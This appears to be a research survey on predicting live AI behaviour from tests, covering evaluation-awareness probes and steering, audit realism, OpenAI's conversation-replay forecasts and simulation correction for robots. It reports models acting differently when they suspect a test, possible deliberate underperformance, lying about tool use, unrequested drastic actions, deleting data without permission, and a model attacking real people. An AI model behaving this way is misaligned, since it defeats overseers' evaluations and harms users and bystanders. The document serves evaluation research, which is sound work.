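Researchers have tried to read recognition from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts in which one addressed a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Averaging the difference in activations over the pairs gives a direction *v*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the score is:

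*s* = *a* · *v*

A higher score means the prompt looks more like live use. In all six open models tested, the score separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5) at the best layer. Part of this separation may come from differences in topic and style between the two sets of prompts.

Across individual prompts, the scores correlated only weakly with the models' stated awareness of being tested (at most 0.19 in absolute value), partly because at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of it. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made models mention tests more often, so the direction is related to the idea of a test, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has recognised a particular one.

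To check such methods properly, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know when a model had recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training made the model discuss tests much less often in its reasoning, although on one set of exam questions it still mentioned them in 20% of cases, compared with 43% for the original model. They then used the symbol as the label for whether the model had recognised a test.

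When the prompt identified it as one of these models, it added § to 99.7% of its answers to one set of exam questions and to 14.8% of its answers in ordinary chats. It added § to only 5% of its answers to harmful requests in a safety benchmark, but to 94.3% when the prompt also called the interaction an evaluation. None of the three families of methods tried, including ten versions of the approach above, reliably predicted from the activations when § would appear.

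The symbol is an imperfect label and probably missed some cases, because the original model had mentioned an intention to test it in 14% of replies to those harmful requests. The methods were also built on the original model and might work better if fitted to the trained one. Even so, their failure on a model that relied on such conspicuous cues means that a low probe reading cannot rule out that a model has recognised a test.

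### How much difference could recognition make?

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tasks as tests, and behaves unsafely with probability *u*₁ on those and *u*₀ on the rest. Its overall rate is:

unsafe rate = *r* × *u*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *u*₀

If *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the same in both settings, recognition contributes (*r*live − *r*test) × (*u*₁ − *u*₀) to the gap between simulation and live use. This contribution is zero for a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless.

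In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a test, against 39% otherwise. If recognition caused that whole difference and the model never suspected a test in live use, its live unsafe rate would be 39%. The rate in testing would be 36% if the model recognised a fifth of the tests, and about 25% if it recognised 96% of them. In the second case, testing would understate the live rate by more than a third.

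But the difference may have another cause, because a crude, obvious hazard both looks more like a test and is easier to refuse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, then guessed that the test wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured. The same suspicion could have led it to refuse. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

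### Experiments that change the belief

Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by editing the model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed remarks about being tested, and found that such remarks made covert actions less common. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. The results are compatible because covert actions and ordinary answers may not be equally sensitive to awareness of being tested, but no single figure can describe the effect of that awareness on both.

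The size of a change in awareness also limits how much of a change in behaviour it can explain. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, training against scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both figures cover the same runs, the increase in such remarks could account for at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall. Unspoken recognition could account for more, but nobody measured it.

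Researchers can use steering to look beyond a model's written reasoning. They find an internal direction associated with tests, as Heidari and colleagues did, and weaken it while the model works. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, weakening one direction, which contrasted testing with conversation, led to moderately more misaligned behaviour and fewer remarks about tests, according to a system card passage quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*. Other directions had much smaller effects, as did random ones. The random directions served as a control because any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

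For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Longterm Wiki reports that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9% under steering. Remarks about tests fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, so the steering left much of the recognition in place in some conditions, and the full effect might be larger.

Donnelly and colleagues report that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found the effect of steering on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction from model to model. A steering direction found by contrasting two kinds of prompt may also represent other ideas, such as general suspicion, so some of the change in behaviour might have nothing to do with tests.

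*Value Leakage*, which studies whether a model's own values bias its answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The researchers reasoned that the note would have changed nothing if the models had already known this. Because it did have an effect, they concluded that hidden awareness was unlikely to explain the bias. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because such a note also works as a warning to be careful and could affect a model that already suspected a test.

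Some models therefore act differently when they recognise a test, usually in the way the test seems to reward. In the system cards and papers that measure the effect on misaligned behaviour, it has been a few percentage points.

Recognising a test can also lower a model's score when the test measures dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately score low on such a test.

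### When models behave worse in the test

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they met during a task, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of live use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of live ones.

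Models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed a test. The success rate was 46.1% across all test attempts, and 61.3% when the model correctly guessed in its reasoning that the test was about respecting warnings. In some other attempts, the model thought it was being tested for resistance to prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has good reason to ignore it, and only 22.8% of these attempts succeeded.

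Wrong guesses probably do not explain the whole gap. If the models had done as well in every attempt as in those where they guessed correctly, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, enough to close the smallest of the six gaps but not the largest. The test cases also matched the live ones only approximately, so the live warnings may have been easier to respect.

The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in live use. As with many of the robot simulators, the ranking carried over to live use better than the success rates did.

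### Making tests more realistic

Developers often test for misbehaviour with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the users and software that the tested model deals with. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how convincing these audits are by showing the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picked the audit, so 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

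Researchers have tried two ways to make audits more like live use. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the audit continues with the version that the copy rates as most like live use. DISH runs the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that it gets the same instructions and tool descriptions as in live use.

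| Model tested | All audits: standard | All audits: critique refinement | Coding audits: standard | Coding audits: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the methods gave every model its highest win rate in the coding audits, though GPT-5.5's was still only 9%. GPT-5.5's win rate was 1% or less with an older filter that scores each step for realism and sends implausible ones back for revision.

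Refinement also made models mention tests less often. But Opus 4.8 still picked out the real transcript 93% of the time, so the audits were less convincing than the drop in mentions suggests. Copies of the same model both shaped and judged the audits, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect that model's idea of realism.

An audit can also become more realistic by drifting away from what it was meant to test. The refined audits followed their instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, where the average score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. But the gains in realism remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only audits that stayed on topic.

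Unrealistic tests can hide misbehaviour or overstate it. Standard audits tended to state a harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. It went along more often when the more realistic audits placed the harm inside routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, but the more realistic audits seldom created the extreme situation that triggered this. A study of Gemini agents cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues found that measured sabotage fell close to zero when the surroundings were realistic and the agents got fewer nudges to misbehave.

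### Replaying real work

In 2026, Ivanov and Africa described another approach, LURE, which replays a real agent's session and adds the test request only at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that the result is nearly as realistic as genuine conversations.

Replay is harder when the new model does something the old one did not, because no recorded response exists. Williams and colleagues used a language model to generate the missing tool responses for coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A detector based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated endings. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about as often as guessing would.

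That is a much better result than any of the audits achieved, but it comes from only one detector, GPT-5.4. The tested model, the newer GPT-5.5, might have detected cues that GPT-5.4 missed. Replays also cover only the kinds of work people have already done, while many audits are meant to create situations that are rare or too dangerous to wait for.

### Does realism solve the problem?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish between test recognition that comes from unrealistic surroundings and recognition that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce only the first kind. An agent that finds proof of fraud, an unlocked email account and an order to keep quiet in one afternoon has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the software is.

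The surroundings are still a large part of the problem, though. Ahlqvist and colleagues removed the effect of the task by starting audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and comparing each audit with the original session. Even the best single method had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

Stronger models also notice more. In another experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the same auditor tested three Claude models, with and without an earlier form of critique refinement:

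| Model tested | Standard audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

Refinement helped with all three models, but Opus 4.7 found the refined audits about as unconvincing as Sonnet 4.6 found the standard ones, so the added realism offset roughly one step up in capability. Haiku's figures are odd because a rate above 50% means that it found invented transcripts more realistic than real ones. OpenAI expects realism to remain a problem, because test environments that convince one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and a single inconsistent tool response can reveal that even a replay of real work is a test.

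A test can be accurate even if the model can recognise it. By the formula above, recognition adds nothing to the gap if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings and reacts to the suspicion in the same way. The Codex records show that some live work also arouses suspicion. Even if the two rates matched, though, a model that mistook a real situation for a test could do real damage.

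In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's remark that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of what caused its action. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as an important sign of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

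## Can live behaviour be predicted from simulation with a known error?

A test that differs from live use can still support a release decision if developers know how wrong its results tend to be. One way to find out is to write down a forecast before release and check it afterwards, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT. Another is to run a few trials both in simulation and live, and use the differences to correct the scores from many simulated trials, as a group of roboticists has done for a robot arm.

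### Forecasting from old conversations

OpenAI's replay method is mainly meant to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, though it also makes tests hard to recognise. Before replacing model *Y* with model *X*, the company takes a random sample of recent conversations with *Y*, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has *X* write the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The company then finalises the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and uses it to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After release, the same grader labels a sample of *X*'s real replies, and the company compares the two counts.

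Williams and colleagues write *r*(*X*→*Y*) for the rate at which *X* misbehaves when it continues *Y*'s conversations, and *r*(*X*) for its rate in live use. The replay rate is itself the forecast:

*r*(*X*) ≈ *r*(*X*→*Y*)

If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies contain harassment, the forecast for live use is 20 per 100,000. The error is the larger of the forecast and live rates divided by the smaller, so it is 1.5 if the forecast is 10 and the live rate is 15, or the reverse.

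The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. It covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, outside developers and conversations with attached files. The measured errors therefore apply only to that part of OpenAI's traffic.

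### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. In 13 cases, the live rate of a disallowed kind of content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted it in seven (54%).

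Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change in either direction. In the ten cases where both methods made a prediction, the replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes cannot reveal a change.

The replay predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts the rates because it gets the direction by comparing two simulated rates. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the simulated harassment rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the live rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The replay correctly predicted a rise but underestimated GPT-5.1's rate by nearly half.

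OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median error of 1.5. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of release and behaviour. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates would not change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

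These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
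| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The replay did better at finding the behaviour when it was new. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulated release of that model.

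The GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse under a rule that gives more weight to common behaviours. Calculator hacking accounts for most of that difference.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where it mattered most. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose live rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. However, choosing behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold guarantees that the no-change forecast will be wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. The stronger argument for the replay is that missing a large rise does more harm than slightly misjudging a stable rate. Its forecast for lying about tools, for example, would have given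 useful warning of a threefold rise.

OpenAI filed its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then made the replay more realistic and filed a new set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the replay look better than competing methods.

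The forecasts made before the release predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts did, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). In the corrected analysis the difference is just significant (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was live and then had it replay its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to live rate splits into two factors:

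*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*) = [*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*→*X*)] × [*r*(*X*→*X*) / *r*(*X*)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations by comparing old conversations with new ones inside the replay. The second measures the effect of the replay environment by comparing a replay of the model's own conversations with what it really did. These two parts are multiplied, unlike the parts of agent A's score in the first section, which were added.

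Suppose a model misbehaves 40 times per 100,000 replies in live use, 20 times when it replays its own conversations in simulation, and 30 times when it replays the old model's conversations there. The simulated environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the live rate, which is too low by a factor of 1.33. If engineers fixed only the environment, the forecast would rise to 60 and the error would grow, because the forecast would then be too high by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues found that the two errors sometimes partly cancelled in this way.

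For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because the replay generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. If they are right, engineers can fix this kind of fault more easily than they can predict what people will type.

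Changes in conversations over time still matter. The live rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed its system prompts and other settings during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

Repairing the simulator also makes its past record less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime. It could still measure the environment's share of the error by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median for this error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for behaviours such as deception. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of those for deception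 and similar behaviour.

OpenAI now also forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the old and new models, which cancels out any distortion that affects both equally. To get a rate, a developer could apply the simulated change to the old model's live rate. For GPT-5.4 and harassment, this gives a forecast of about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the live rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, however, this method brings four forecasts closer to the live rate and moves four further away, two of them only slightly.

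### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a language model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation has to include failures, such as brief service outages, because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.

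Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the original sessions, which suggests that the simulated environment added little error. OpenAI describes the differences as only just within the margin of error.

The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it found a rise of similar size. This is encouraging, but the forecast was not blind, because some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gives no figures for the rise in real use.

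OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true fall could plausibly be between about 30% and 69%. Most kinds of misbehaviour became rarer, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

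Part of the fall may come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour rather than from the model misbehaving less. The monitor relies largely on a model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less evidence of what the model is doing. A model that misbehaved just as often but wrote less about it would also be flagged less often. OpenAI's other tests suggest a real improvement, but the replay alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

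### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continue 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Simulations using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

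Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a live rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a limit.

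The old conversations could still reveal new faults. On WildChat messages written long before GPT-5.1 existed, the model showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in live use. The forecasts were much worse for behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these behaviours than for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll's average error across all forms of deception and similar misbehaviour is only 3.6. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, so these conversations are not much like an agent's work.

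Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for those forms of misbehaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident answer gives no sign that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judge model found anything wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, an audit tool in which one model invents scenarios for another, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement does not show that either test predicts live behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may be measuring ordinary faults, such as invented facts, more than the serious misconduct Petri is designed to find.

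### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

A roboticist can often run the new policy a few times on the real machine before relying on it. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses such trials to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated ones. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few exact measurements. Astronomers can use the same technique to count spiral galaxies, for example, when software has classified all the images and people have checked only some of them.

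The developer runs *N* scenarios in simulation only, and another *n* both in simulation and on the robot. If *f* is a simulated score and *y* a real one, the simplest version of the estimate is:

estimated real score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)

The first term is the average score in the simulation-only trials. The second is the average of the real score minus the simulated score in the paired trials, and adding it removes the simulator's bias. In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further paired trials, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 66% on the robot. The estimated success rate on the robot is 80 + (66 − 78) = 68%.

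Whether this is more precise than the 50 real trials alone depends on how often the pairs disagree. The standard error is approximately:

√[var(*f*) / *N* + var(*y* − *f*) / *n*]

Suppose that eight pairs succeed only in simulation and two only on the robot. The difference *y* − *f* is then −1 eight times, +1 twice and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 10/50 − 0.12² ≈ 0.186, so the standard error is √(0.16/1,000 + 0.186/50), or about 6.2 points. If 12 pairs succeed only in simulation and six only on the robot, the estimate is still 68%, but it is less precise:

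| Method (invented figures) | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 66% | 6.7 points |
| Corrected simulation, 10 pairs disagree | 68% | 6.2 points |
| Corrected simulation, 18 pairs disagree | 68% | 8.4 points |

With 18 disagreements, the developer would do better to ignore the simulation. Even with 12, the standard error would be 6.8 points, slightly too high for the simulation to help. Running more simulations hardly helps, because the small number of pairs causes nearly all of the error. With ten disagreements, unlimited simulated trials would reduce the standard error only from 6.2 to 6.1 points.

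Simulation can therefore help only if the difference *y* − *f* varies less than the real score *y*. When simulated and real scores vary equally, the paired outcomes must have a correlation above 0.5. This is a stricter requirement than ranking policies correctly. Hickok's simulator ranked five systems correctly, but across the 225 pairs of trials the differences had a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the real outcomes. Applying this correction to all the pairs together would have made the estimate of real success slightly less precise.

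Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 (the arm did not grasp the object) to 1 (full success). To reduce chance differences between simulated and real scores, they used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, and averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions.

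One policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on 60 objects in both real trials and simulation, and on 700 others in simulation alone. The paired scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and adding the simulation results made the 90% confidence interval 14% narrower than with the real trials alone. An interval that narrow would otherwise have required about 80 real trials, so simulation reduced the number needed by a little over 25%. For a version of the policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

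When π0 started from three easy positions, no version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the real trials alone. The policy averaged 0.98 on the robot and 0.93 in simulation, but the paired scores were unrelated, and the differences between them varied twice as much as the real scores. A policy that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict, so the method may be least useful for the reliable systems that companies most want to release.

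Developers can calculate both variances from the pairs before they run thousands of simulations. But if they calculated both intervals and kept the narrower one, the true score would lie outside it more often than they planned. Badithela and colleagues therefore offer a cautious version that divides the permitted error rate between the two intervals.

The guarantee for these intervals also requires the paired and simulation-only scenarios to be random draws from the same population. The experiments only approximated this, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate online library. In the successful π0 test, the policy averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The correction therefore estimates the real score at about 0.78, although the robot averaged 0.825. Paired trials cannot remove bias from simulating a different set of objects.

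SureSim estimates an average score, whereas SimVerity's risk estimates concern whether a particular simulated pass will also hold live.

### Rare failures

Both methods rely on events that happen often enough to count. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 100,000 replays produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that writes 100 million replies a day could fail 3,000 times a day. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

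Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than the 3/*n* rule implies, because the audit may miss some occurrences. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 live conversations. Allowing for up to ten such kinds, they concluded that none was more common than about 3 in 100,000, whereas the 3/*n* rule would give a limit of less than 1 in 200,000. Their evidence that the audit can detect new misbehaviour comes from one fairly common case, calculator hacking.

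Developers can look for rare failures more efficiently by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause them, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a dangerous kind of answer can occur only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. If 100,000 replays of those conversations produce no such answer, its rate in all conversations is below about 3 in 10 million. But this limit holds only if the developers are right that the failure can't occur in other conversations, such as those about cooking.

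### New abilities and unreliable graders

Old conversations contain only what people asked of old models. If a new model can book flights, nobody will have asked its predecessor to rebook one after a cancellation. The GPT-5 models studied differed fairly little from one another, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed greatly. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it leaves out how people respond to the new model. Early experiments with several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

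The forecasts also depend on the grader. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so a good match shows that the grader gives similar counts in both settings, but those counts could still be wrong. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies contain a real lie, and the grader flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 50 others, for a count of 60. If a new model lies twice as often, the count rises only to 70, so a forecast of 60 would look accurate even though the rate of lying had doubled.

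A grader that misses failures instead makes the estimated failure rate too low. If it catches only half of them, 100,000 replays with no flags put an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6 in 100,000, not 3. Comparing forecasts with later counts reveals neither problem, so developers also need people to check a sample of the replies, including some that the grader passed.

### Shadow running and staged release

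A developer can also try the new system on live requests before giving it full control, either in shadow mode or in a staged release, where a small group uses it first.

| Method | Inputs | Who or what the outputs affect | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past conversations | Nobody | The live service and new kinds of request |
| Shadow running | Live requests | Nobody | People's responses to the new system |
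| Staged release | Live requests | A small group | Rare failures and the responses of everyone else |

For a chatbot, shadow running is similar to a replay, in that the new model writes single replies to conversations that another model is conducting. But shadow running uses current messages and can run on the live serving stack, so it would avoid much of the environment error that made the forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate. A system that acts through tools still needs simulated tools, since a shadow agent with real ones might refund a customer a second time.

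Shadow running exposed the stale feature values behind the poor live results of DoorDash's advertisement model, without showing anyone a worse advertisement. No amount of testing on the original stored data would have revealed this fault. The case is good evidence for shadow running, but one case cannot show how often it finds such faults.

OpenAI now releases its strongest models in stages. It began GPT-6 Astra with restricted use by its own staff, and based the public monitoring system on the one it developed for them. It gave partners a preview of GPT-5.6 before the general release, and at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. These examples don't show how many faults staged release catches. Anthropic also released changes to small groups first, and still missed the three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in 2025.

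A small group of customers produces little data on rare failures. Suppose a service writes 10 million replies a day and uses a new model for 1% of them. The company needs three million replies from the new model, which takes 30 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million replies. About three failures would reach customers during that month, compared with ten a day after a full release.

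The group also has to resemble the rest of the users. OpenAI treats results from its own staff as evidence about internal risks, not as a measure of how the model will behave for the public. A random 1% of customers is more representative, but some reactions appear only on a larger scale. If a bank tries a stricter fraud model on 1% of accounts, fraudsters may not notice and change tactics until the bank applies it to every account.
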